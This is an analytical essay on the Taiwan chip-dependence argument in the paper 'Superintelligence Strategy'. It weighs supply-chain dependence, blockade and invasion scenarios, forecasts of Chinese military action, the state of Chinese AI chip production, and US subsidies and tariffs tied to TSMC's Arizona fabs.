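# The Taiwan chip-dependence argument in "Superintelligence Strategy"

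## What the paper argues about Taiwan and AI chips

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nearly all of the most powerful ones come from factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat this dependence as a strategic vulnerability and call on states to subsidise domestic chip factories. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They released the paper in March 2025 in two versions, one for general readers and a longer Expert Version with a section titled "Manufacture AI Chips".

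"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than the world's experts at almost every intellectual task. The strategy has three pillars: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under the deterrence regime, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states are discouraged from bidding for AI dominance because they can expect rivals to sabotage their projects. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The chip argument belongs to the competitiveness pillar, alongside advice on military uses of AI, drone factories, immigration rules for AI scientists and laws for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for people).

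The chip argument is a minor part of this scheme. *Superintelligence Strategy* tells readers at the end of its chapter on deterrence that the principal idea is complete and that they may skip to the conclusion. Hendrycks (2025) announced the paper to an online forum in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* and picked out several arguments "worth highlighting", but chip manufacturing was not one of them. The executive summary he posted there does recommend domestic capacity as a way to "sidestep geopolitical risks in Taiwan". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* mentions domestic manufacturing in a single line, as protection against shocks such as an invasion of the island. Because the argument is short, much of its support has to come from elsewhere in the paper or from what Hendrycks has said since.

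### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies, and usually several countries, before it is used. The first step is design, which produces a set of files specifying the position of every transistor and wire. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most designers are large American companies, with Nvidia in the lead, AMD competing with it, and Broadcom developing chips jointly with data-centre operators such as Google. These companies generally don't own factories that could make the chips.

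That job falls to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Its factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the fab then etches away or deposits material following the pattern. Workers cut the finished wafer into separate pieces, or dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the leading foundry and the main manufacturer of many advanced processors. Samsung, in South Korea, also runs advanced fabs, and some plants in the United States have begun production with money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing.

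A processor die is of little use for AI by itself, because training and running a large model requires moving data very quickly between processor and memory. AI chips therefore include high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists three major suppliers of this memory: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. After fabrication, advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one chip. Other manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and fit the boards into server racks. An operator installs the racks in a data centre, where switches, network adapters and optical links let thousands of chips work on the same task.

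Taiwan is central to three of these stages: advanced fabrication, packaging and server manufacturing. Building a fab in another country reduces dependence on Taiwan in only one of them. Taiwan also depends on other countries. Japan is a leading source of the wafers, chemicals and light-sensitive coatings that fabs use, and the designs come mostly from the United States.

In a podcast later in March 2025 (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025), Hendrycks said that Western-allied countries contribute over 90 percent of the value added in the AI chip supply chain, but acknowledged that the chain ends in Taiwan. The West's large share gives it leverage over what Taiwan can make, but doesn't protect it if the last steps stop, because chip designs can't be made into chips without a fab.

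### The argument in five premises

The section on manufacturing (6.2.1 of the Expert Version) relies on an earlier one about chips and power (3.1.1). Together they come down to this:

1. AI chips are becoming the basis of national power.
2. High-end AI chips have a single source, Taiwan.
3. Many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade in double digits, that is, at 10 percent or more.
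4. An invasion would hurt the West's AI much more than China's, because China invests heavily in its own chips, and it could reverse the Western lead.
5. Subsidies can cover the extra cost of domestic fabs.

The conclusion is that states should build them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about national power, because without it a cutoff of AI chips would be a serious industrial problem and little more. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that AI systems able to do skilled work turn capital into labour, so a country's strength depends on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Hendrycks said in the podcast interview that a company with about 200 human researchers could run 100,000 AI researchers around the clock once AI can do AI research. The number it can run depends on its chips.

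As evidence that chips matter this much, "Superintelligence Strategy" reports a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute (computing power) that went into an AI model and its score on standard benchmarks. It adds that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. This evidence about models and companies supports the view that a country cut off from new chips would fall behind in building AI. Predicting how much that would affect the country's power requires a forecast about automation, and a reader who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy could accept the correlation and still doubt the forecast.

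The single-source claim is only about high-end AI chips. It would be false of chips in general, which many countries make. An article in Lawfare makes an almost equally strong claim, that virtually all of the leading AI chips come from Taiwan. The dependence matters because there is no substitute at short notice. If Samsung or an American plant could take over the orders within a few months, dependence on Taiwan would be only an inconvenience.

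"Superintelligence Strategy" reports other people's estimates of the likelihood of war and makes none of its own. Hendrycks was more specific in the interview, saying that many forecasters put the chance of an invasion this decade at "20 percent plus" and some put it higher. He also discussed a blockade, in which China would cut off the island's sea and air traffic by force without landing troops. Including blockades can only raise the probability of a chip cutoff, but a blockade is a different kind of event because it might leave the fabs intact and end in a settlement.

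Timing also matters, and the five premises leave it out. If the chance of invasion is 20 percent over ten years and the risk is constant from year to year, the chance is about 2.2 percent a year, or 10.6 percent over the first five years. Slightly more than half of the ten-year risk would therefore fall before a fab that took five years to build up reached full production. The five years are only an illustration, but any realistic delay makes the remedy less valuable, and a risk that peaks early reduces its value further.

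The premise comparing the West and China contains two claims. The weaker is that the West would lose its lead. In the interview, Hendrycks reasoned that the two sides are roughly level in models and data, and that China has something of an edge in energy because it builds power plants faster. The main American advantage is therefore compute, which depends on the supply of chips. The stronger claim is that China would take the lead, which requires its own chip production to continue while the West's supply is cut off. The paper mentions the CHIPS Act only as a comparison, noting that China spends about as much on its chip industry every year as the Act provides in total. Hendrycks put the annual figure at roughly $50 billion.

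Spending is a poor guide to output, however, and a reversal would also take time. Chips already in data centres would keep working after an invasion, and a cutoff would affect only the supply of new ones. The West would therefore keep its lead until China's additional production exceeded the initial gap in installed chips. If the West began ten units ahead and China then added one more unit a year than the West, China would take ten years to catch up. If it added five more a year, it would take two. Whether an invasion would reverse the lead or only narrow it slowly depends on quantities that the premise does not specify.

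The last premise is only about money. Fabs at home cost more than fabs in Taiwan, and private companies will not pay the difference for the sake of national security, so the state should. This is a standard and sound case for a subsidy, but it leaves open whether a country can find the engineers, or obtain packaging and memory outside Asia.

The paper's argument is not a defence of the CHIPS Act. Hendrycks complained in the interview that much of the Act's money went to Intel, which in his view "doesn't even make serious AI chips", and he described the law as largely a reaction to shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. He wanted support aimed specifically at AI chips.

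### Whose supply, and made where

Hendrycks and colleagues are imprecise about who should build the fabs. In the section on manufacturing they write mostly of "the world", "nations" and "the West", and less of the United States, although American readers are the obvious audience. They propose domestic fabs in some passages and "guaranteed supply chains" for Western countries in others. The second aim is looser, because an American government could meet it with chips from Japan, South Korea or Germany if it trusted those countries to keep delivering in a war. Hendrycks seemed content with the looser aim when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues, suggesting that other allies could start manufacturing if the United States did less.

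The difference matters in practice because onshoring (moving production into one's own country) is more expensive and is harder for small states. Few Western countries could support a leading-edge fab, a factory that mass-produces chips using the most advanced processes, and it would make little sense for each of them to try. The conclusion is implausible as advice to every nation separately, but much easier to defend as advice to a group of allies to make enough high-end chips somewhere outside Taiwan.

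"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes measuring progress by the percentage of high-end AI chips that a country makes domestically, which fits only the narrower reading. A chip from an allied country would not count, even if its supply were perfectly secure. It is also somewhat unclear what "makes" covers. A processor fabricated in the United States but packaged in Taiwan could count as American, yet it would be unobtainable in a blockade. The percentage also doesn't reflect volume, so a country that makes half of a small number of chips scores better than one that makes a third of a very large number.

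"Superintelligence Strategy" compares the scale of effort it proposes to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and in particular to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium. Oak Ridge received more of the project's money than any other site, including the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapons. The lesson for AI is that the costly and decisive part of a technology can be the industrial production of its main input. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same comparison to argue for restricting access to AI chips, which it says states should treat like enriched uranium to keep them from rogue actors. The two uses are compatible, since a state can produce a material in quantity and still guard it closely.

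The Oak Ridge comparison fits less easily with the deterrence pillar. "Superintelligence Strategy" firmly opposes a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. It argues that satellites would find the site and rivals would sabotage it, because no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. But if chips are the basis of national power, a rival that saw the United States pull far ahead in making them would have some of the same reasons for alarm. Fabs are also hard to hide, and the paper includes them among the places where insiders could carry out covert sabotage.

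Hendrycks answered in the interview that states can compete over AI chips, robotics and drones without upsetting the balance, but not over superintelligence. This seems right for fabs that only replace Taiwanese output, which would leave the United States with the supply it already has, but less clearly right for a programme on the scale of Oak Ridge. Taiwan's own safety is not among the premises, though many people believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the island's importance in chips deters an attack or gives others a reason to defend it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) discusses American cooperation with Taiwan in those terms.

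### Earlier versions of the argument

Schmidt had been making a version of this case for four years. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defence. Schmidt chaired it, and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work was vice chair, according to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States no longer manufactured the world's most sophisticated chips, and that the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from a single plant with "just 110 miles of water" between it and America's main strategic competitor. Schmidt told reporters that heavy dependence on Taiwan was inevitably risky given China's hostility to the island, according to the Asia Business Daily's *US Faces AI Leadership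 Crisis Due to High Taiwan Dependence in Semiconductors*.

Work made an early version of the reversal claim. At the report's release, he said the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware and "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind, in remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced. He was talking about China absorbing Taiwan, and the most natural reading is that China would move ahead by taking over the island's industry. In the 2025 paper, China gains because it can fall back on its own industry. This newer argument still holds if the fabs are wrecked in the fighting or their staff flee, but it depends much more on how good China's domestic chips are.

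In June 2022 Schmidt returned to the subject in the *Wall Street Journal* with Graham Allison, an international relations scholar known for warning that the United States and China could be heading for war. They urged the United States to reduce its dependence on both Taiwan and South Korea for the chips used in products from smartphones to ballistic missiles. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), they proposed giving TSMC and Samsung incentives to work with American designers and build more in the United States.

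Congress had not yet passed the proposed $50 billion in subsidies. In the passage that appears in Hot Air's *Semiconductor dependency imperils American security* (2022), Schmidt and Allison warned that even with that money, American investment would be only a third of what the Chinese government would spend. They also wrote of the need to deter Beijing from "seizing" the chips, which is closer to Work's worry than to the later worry. A month later, *Pass the Chips, Please* (2022), a press release from the office of Republican congressman Michael McCaul, reprinted an editorial by Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass that cited Schmidt and Allison's article as part of the case for the chips bill.

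By 2025 the CHIPS Act was law, and Schmidt and his new co-authors had narrowed the argument. They no longer cited South Korea as a source of risk, and they focused on the chips that train and run AI, a far smaller class than the chips in phones and missiles. This focus makes the programme cheaper and easier to target. It also makes the case for subsidies depend more on the belief that AI will decide which states are powerful. Schmidt and Allison's earlier concern about missiles did not depend on that belief.

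## How likely a cutoff is and who would lose most

### How much depends on Taiwan

In 2024, Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's production capacity for the most advanced logic chips (the kind that process data rather than store it) and 31 percent for less advanced ones, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue.

The 62 percent share is far below the sole-source dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it covers a much wider class of chips, including processors for phones and PCs, some of which Samsung and Intel make in their own fabs. The leading designers of AI chips send nearly all their orders to TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that OpenAI recently joined them with its first in-house AI chip.

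For packaging and servers, the evidence is mostly examples of companies rather than percentages. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the same article. AMD's competing system, Helios, needs two Taiwanese packaging firms, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware, and server makers such as Wiwynn and Wistron. The dependence premise therefore holds for finished AI chips.

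### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

Hendrycks and colleagues write only about an invasion. China has at least two other ways to interrupt the chip supply, and each would affect the fabs differently.

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect vessels bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. At *Report Launch* (2025), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. He thought China could use alleged violations of its own laws, including laws on making or exporting chips, as a pretext. Processors are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so a quarantine of shipping alone would hurt the fabs mainly by restricting their supplies of fuel and materials. A think-tank report covered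 by Fox News estimated that an "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's electricity generation within weeks.

Taiwan is badly placed to withstand a full blockade because it imports about 97 percent of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade, each simulating up to 20 weeks. For each week, the researchers worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could generate with what arrived. In most games they fixed in advance how far each side would escalate, from coast guard boardings to attacks on American bases in Japan, but in five the players decided.

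The researchers also calculated what would happen if nothing got through. Natural gas would run out in about 10 days, according to a passage quoted in The Strategist. By week nine, the coal would be gone too, and electricity production would have fallen to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reported that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level.

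Convoys changed the outcome considerably. In one game, American and Taiwanese warships escorted merchant ships from Japanese waters. Electricity fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level but recovered fully by week 20, though more than 100 merchant ships were lost. In one of the worst games, China attacked the power grid and American airbases in Japan and Guam, and Taiwan could meet only 24 percent of electricity demand. Even in the game with the full recovery, the government would have had to choose for some weeks between supplying fabs and supplying everyone else.

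Fabs that survived a blockade intact would still take time to recover. A fab that has lost power is slow to restart, and these fabs would also have gone without imported chemicals and the foreign engineers who service their machines.

An invasion would damage the fabs much more. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes a CSIS wargame that simulated an amphibious landing 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

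Whether there is a war may matter more for the chip supply than who wins it, because the West could win and still lose the fabs. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even with precise weapons, since many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centres. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. China would probably blockade the island at the same time.

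Bloomberg Economics puts the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world output. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions that trade between the two countries stops completely and that the war lasts a year, although the analysts think a few months is plausible. They also assume that production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent in a war and by 60 percent in a blockade, so a blockade would be almost as bad for electronics as a war while it lasted.

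### What the forecasts support

Hendrycks and colleagues cite nobody for their "double-digit probability" of an invasion within a decade. There are published estimates, but they answer different questions.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries. *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) reports a survey of 51 American security specialists for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers post and update forecasts, 886 people answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), and 90 answered a related question about a blockade. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) also collects crowd forecasts.

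| Source | Question | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | Will China try to take Taiwan by force? | Ten years from late 2025 | 70% of respondents agree |
| Kavanagh | How likely is a Chinese invasion? | Five years from early 2025 | About 85% of respondents say unlikely or very unlikely |
| casens | Full-scale invasion? | By 2028, as of November 2025 | 10% |
| Metaculus, related question | Full-scale blockade? | By 2030 and by 2035 | 40% and 70% |
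| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island? | Six months from 25 November 2025 | 1% |

The 70 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent had put the chance at 30 percent, presumably none would have agreed that China will try, yet a 30 percent chance would be more than enough to satisfy the premise. Kavanagh's result is also compatible with the premise, since a specialist can call an event unlikely over five years and still give it a 10 percent chance.

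The blockade forecast looks high. A 40 percent chance by 2030 is roughly 12 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's figure of 1 percent for six months unless the risk rises steeply later. Still, specialists seem to regard lesser forms of force as more likely than a landing. Lin, Hart and colleagues found that experts considered a quarantine China's most likely way of coercing Taiwan over the next five years. 80 percent of the experts thought a violent blockade likely if Beijing wanted to force immediate unification.

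American intelligence agencies gave no percentage in their 2026 threat assessment, but they judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification (Reuters, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry "a high risk of failure", according to a passage quoted in Liang's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The agencies also warned that a conflict could disrupt technology supply chains even if the United States stayed out (Taipei Times, 2026).

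By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption purge had set back the Chinese military, and Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election first. The officials saw more danger from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, won a fourth term in a row. The analyst Amanda Hsiao, quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, similarly thought the purge had delayed the invasion option by at least two years. The paper's remedy suits a later risk better than a constant one, because there is more time to build.

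The paper should have cited a source for its "double-digit" estimate, but the estimate is defensible because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of an invasion is *p* every year, the chance of one within ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At 1 percent a year that is about 10 percent, and at 2 percent a year it is about 18 percent. A reader can therefore believe that an invasion is very unlikely next year and still accept the premise. Because the estimate leaves out blockades, it probably understates the chance that chip supplies stop for at least a while.

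### Stock and flow

A cutoff would stop only the flow of new chips, so who would lead afterwards depends on how fast China could add to the chips it already has.

Suppose the West has 100 units of compute and plans to multiply them by 2.5 in a year, adding 150 units to reach 250. A total cutoff would leave it at 100. If fabs elsewhere could make 20 percent of the planned chips, the West would add 30 units and reach 130.

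A rival that starts with 10 units, a number chosen only for this example, and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year would have 25 units after one year and 62.5 after two. It would pass a total frozen at 100 after about two and a half years.

Fabs outside Taiwan, which make the other 20 percent, would protect the West's lead for long only if their output could keep growing during the crisis. If it grows as originally planned, the West's stock after *t* years is 80 + 20 × 2.5ᵗ, against 10 × 2.5ᵗ for the rival, and the rival never catches up. If it stays at 30 units a year, the rival moves ahead after about three and a quarter years.

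The result is also sensitive to the starting ratio. A rival that began with 40 units would pass the frozen total of 100 in one year.

### What China could make on its own

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that China spends the equivalent of the CHIPS Act on chips every year, citing a news report about one state investment fund of $47.5 billion. The fund is close in size to the CHIPS Act's total, but funds of this kind invest over several years. Spread over five years, it would come to $9.5 billion a year.

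Schmidt's 2022 article with Allison implied a larger sum. If $50 billion was a third of what China's government would spend, the total was $150 billion, or $15 billion a year over a decade. The $47.5 billion fund leaves out local-government money, tax breaks and cheap loans, so total support is certainly higher. It could conceivably reach $50 billion in some years, but a report on a single fund can't show that it does so every year.

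Output is a better test. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the foundry SMIC makes many of their processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all of this capacity to Ascend.

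Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow substantially by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

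Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to DeepSeek researchers cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The newer 950PR falls between the H100 and its successor, the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of processors into one system, which uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. China's edge in energy probably lets it supply the extra power more easily than most countries could.

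China has more chips than its own output would suggest, because much of its stock came from abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the compute of that many H100 chips) smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents.

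The United States controls more than 70 percent of the world's deployed computing power, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. China shares the rest with every other country, so it has at most about 43 units for every 100 American ones, and probably a good deal fewer. The stipulated 10 could therefore be too low.

The assumption that China's whole stock would keep growing 2.5-fold is much more doubtful. Smuggled Nvidia chips come from the same Taiwanese fabs as Western orders, so both would stop arriving at the same time. Growth in China's stock would then depend on domestic production, which starts from a very low base.

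Suppose that Nvidia's output in 2026 is 100 units, Huawei's is 4, and Huawei multiplies its output by 2.5 every year after that. Huawei would need slightly more than three years to produce what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. If Huawei started from 1 unit, as it might with only Chinese memory, it would need more than four years. The calculation leaves out other chip designers on both sides and Nvidia's earlier chips, which are part of the stock that China would have to match. Even so, it suggests a reversal would take years.

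By the same figures, the West would stay ahead of Huawei in 2026 if its production outside Taiwan, including packaging and memory, exceeded 4 percent of Nvidia's planned output. The claim that an invasion would deprive the West of most of its growth in compute is therefore much better supported than the claim that China would soon take a decisive lead.

### What could change the result

War could also cut China off from foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. Its chipmakers still rely on that equipment, and export controls already restrict their access to it, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. Wartime sanctions would presumably be stricter. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China keeps its own chips at home, but its manufacturers are still 30 percent short of the chips they need. Its economy shrinks by 11 percent, compared with 6.6 percent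 for the United States and 10.9 percent for the European Union. The West would lose more new AI compute than China, but the United States would lose a smaller share of its economy.

Some developments favour the paper's view. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on the use of overseas foundries by companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A ban would leave China with less to lose from a cutoff. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would also greatly increase China's supply of finished chips, since SMIC can already make more processor dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips. The West's installed stock would not stay at 100, because chips fail and become obsolete.

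China would gain most by capturing the fabs in working order, which Robert Work seemed to fear in 2021. But even then, it might not be able to make many chips. The fabs would still need Japanese chemicals and Dutch and American machinery, and the foreign engineers who keep that machinery running would probably leave. Many of TSMC's own staff might also leave or refuse to work.

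## Whether factories at home remove the dependence

The fifth premise is that subsidies can cover the extra cost of domestic fabs. The United States has been trying to get such fabs built since 2022, first with grants and then also with tariff threats. The main test is the group of factories TSMC is building near Phoenix, Arizona.

### Grants, tax credits and tariffs

The CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests in a chip factory. The credit has no ceiling, so its cost depends on how much companies build. TSMC's award, finalized in November 2024, was $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. Intel won the largest grant, about $7.9 billion.

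President Trump called the Act "horrible" in March 2025 and asked Congress to repeal it. Congress kept the Act and in July raised the tax credit to 35 percent, though companies still had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which was grant money it had promised but not yet paid.

The same month, Trump threatened a tariff of about 100 percent on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building factories in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25 percent on certain advanced chips and exempted chips for American data centres. A trade deal with Taiwan followed within days. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the deal provides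 for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States.

The deal also links tariffs to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building an American fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that used all of the second allowance would make 40 percent of its chips for the American market in the United States and 60 percent abroad, so even the tariff terms are designed for only partial relocation.

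It is hard to say which of these instruments produced TSMC's investments. The company announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, two years before the Act passed. In December 2022, four months after it passed, TSMC (2022) announced a second fab and put the cost of both at about $40 billion. The April 2024 announcement of the preliminary grant also included a third fab, which raised the total to $65 billion. The case that subsidies led to the investment is strongest for the second and third fabs. The grant equalled a tenth of the $65 billion, and the tax credit could have been worth another $16 billion if all the spending qualified.

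Since then TSMC has twice pledged a further $100 billion, in March 2025 and July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls the July pledge a result of the trade deal and mentions no new grant. But on the same day, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, cited strong demand from American customers as well as government support in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

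Both explanations are plausible. Demand explains why TSMC is building so much, since it also plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, where American tariffs give it no reason to build. Tariffs and subsidies better explain why some of the growth is in Arizona, where costs are higher. The tax credit probably still matters too, since TSMC held a groundbreaking for the fifth phase of the Arizona site on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline in the 2025 law.

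### Who pays the extra cost

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to a Chinese transcript of its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its overall gross margin is about 66 percent.

If overseas fabs bring in a tenth of TSMC's revenue, a 2-point loss in the company's overall margin would mean that they earn a margin of 48 percent, compared with 68 percent in Taiwan. A dollar's worth of chips would then cost 52 cents to produce abroad, about 60 percent more than the 32 cents it would cost in Taiwan. This estimate is rough, because the tenth is an assumption and the 2-point loss includes the temporary expense of starting up new fabs. Customers have paid a smaller premium of between 5 and 20 percent for chips from Arizona, according to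 a July 2025 statement by Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive.

A fab with a 48 percent margin would be very profitable, although its owner would earn more in Taiwan. The premise that money can move fabs is therefore right, but it understates how much of the premium companies will pay themselves when chips are scarce. That could change if demand for AI chips fell. Wei told analysts that the schedule for the Arizona investment "will depend on the market situation", so a slump could delay the fabs even if the risk from China stayed the same.

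### Pledges and working fabs

At the December ceremony, Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026) reported the money as new. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant its July pledge and that its official investment in Arizona "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House repeated its higher figure. TSMC's figure is the better one to use because TSMC is making the investment and the Commerce Department had reached the same total in July.

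| Date | Total pledged for Arizona | Fabs in volume production there |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 0 |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 0 |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 0 |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 1 |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 1 |
| December 2026 | $265 billion | 1 |

The working fab has made chips on TSMC's 4-nanometre process since late 2024. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes.) Its yields, the share of dies that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Many people had doubted that TSMC could reproduce its performance abroad.

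The second fab will use a 3-nanometre process. TSMC planned in 2022 to open it in 2026, later postponed the opening to 2028, and then moved it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building is finished, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027, about a year later than first planned.

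The other fabs are further off. TSMC broke ground on the third in spring 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). By April 2026 it had begun early construction of the fourth and of its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The full $265 billion plan covers 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). That sum is more than four times what TSMC is spending on new capacity worldwide in 2026, so completing the plan would take many years even with a determined effort.

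### How much Arizona supplies

Nvidia and Apple still rely mainly on chips made in Taiwan. Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC can process about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona, while its fabs in Taiwan process 250,000 to 300,000 on advanced processes. He puts Arizona's share of TSMC's global supply at 10 to 12 percent, which he thinks helps but doesn't change the situation much. His estimates appear in SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of *New York Times* reporting from December.

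That figure is a share of TSMC's supply. Arizona's share of American demand is somewhat higher, because North American customers account for only about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they buy everything Arizona makes, it meets about 13 to 16 percent of their orders. The City of Phoenix says that Arizona will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes when all the announced fabs are complete. By the same reasoning, that would meet about 40 percent of American customers' orders for those processes, but without a completion date the figure is a weak basis for planning.

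Only part of the output is for AI. Apple expects the number of its chips made in Arizona to pass 100 million by the end of 2026, as Deutscher reported, and most Apple chips go into phones and computers. Production of AI chips began in October 2025, when the fab produced its first wafers for Blackwell, Nvidia's main line of AI chips at the time. Processors for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, need a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona can't make them before the second fab opens.

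### What would still come from Taiwan

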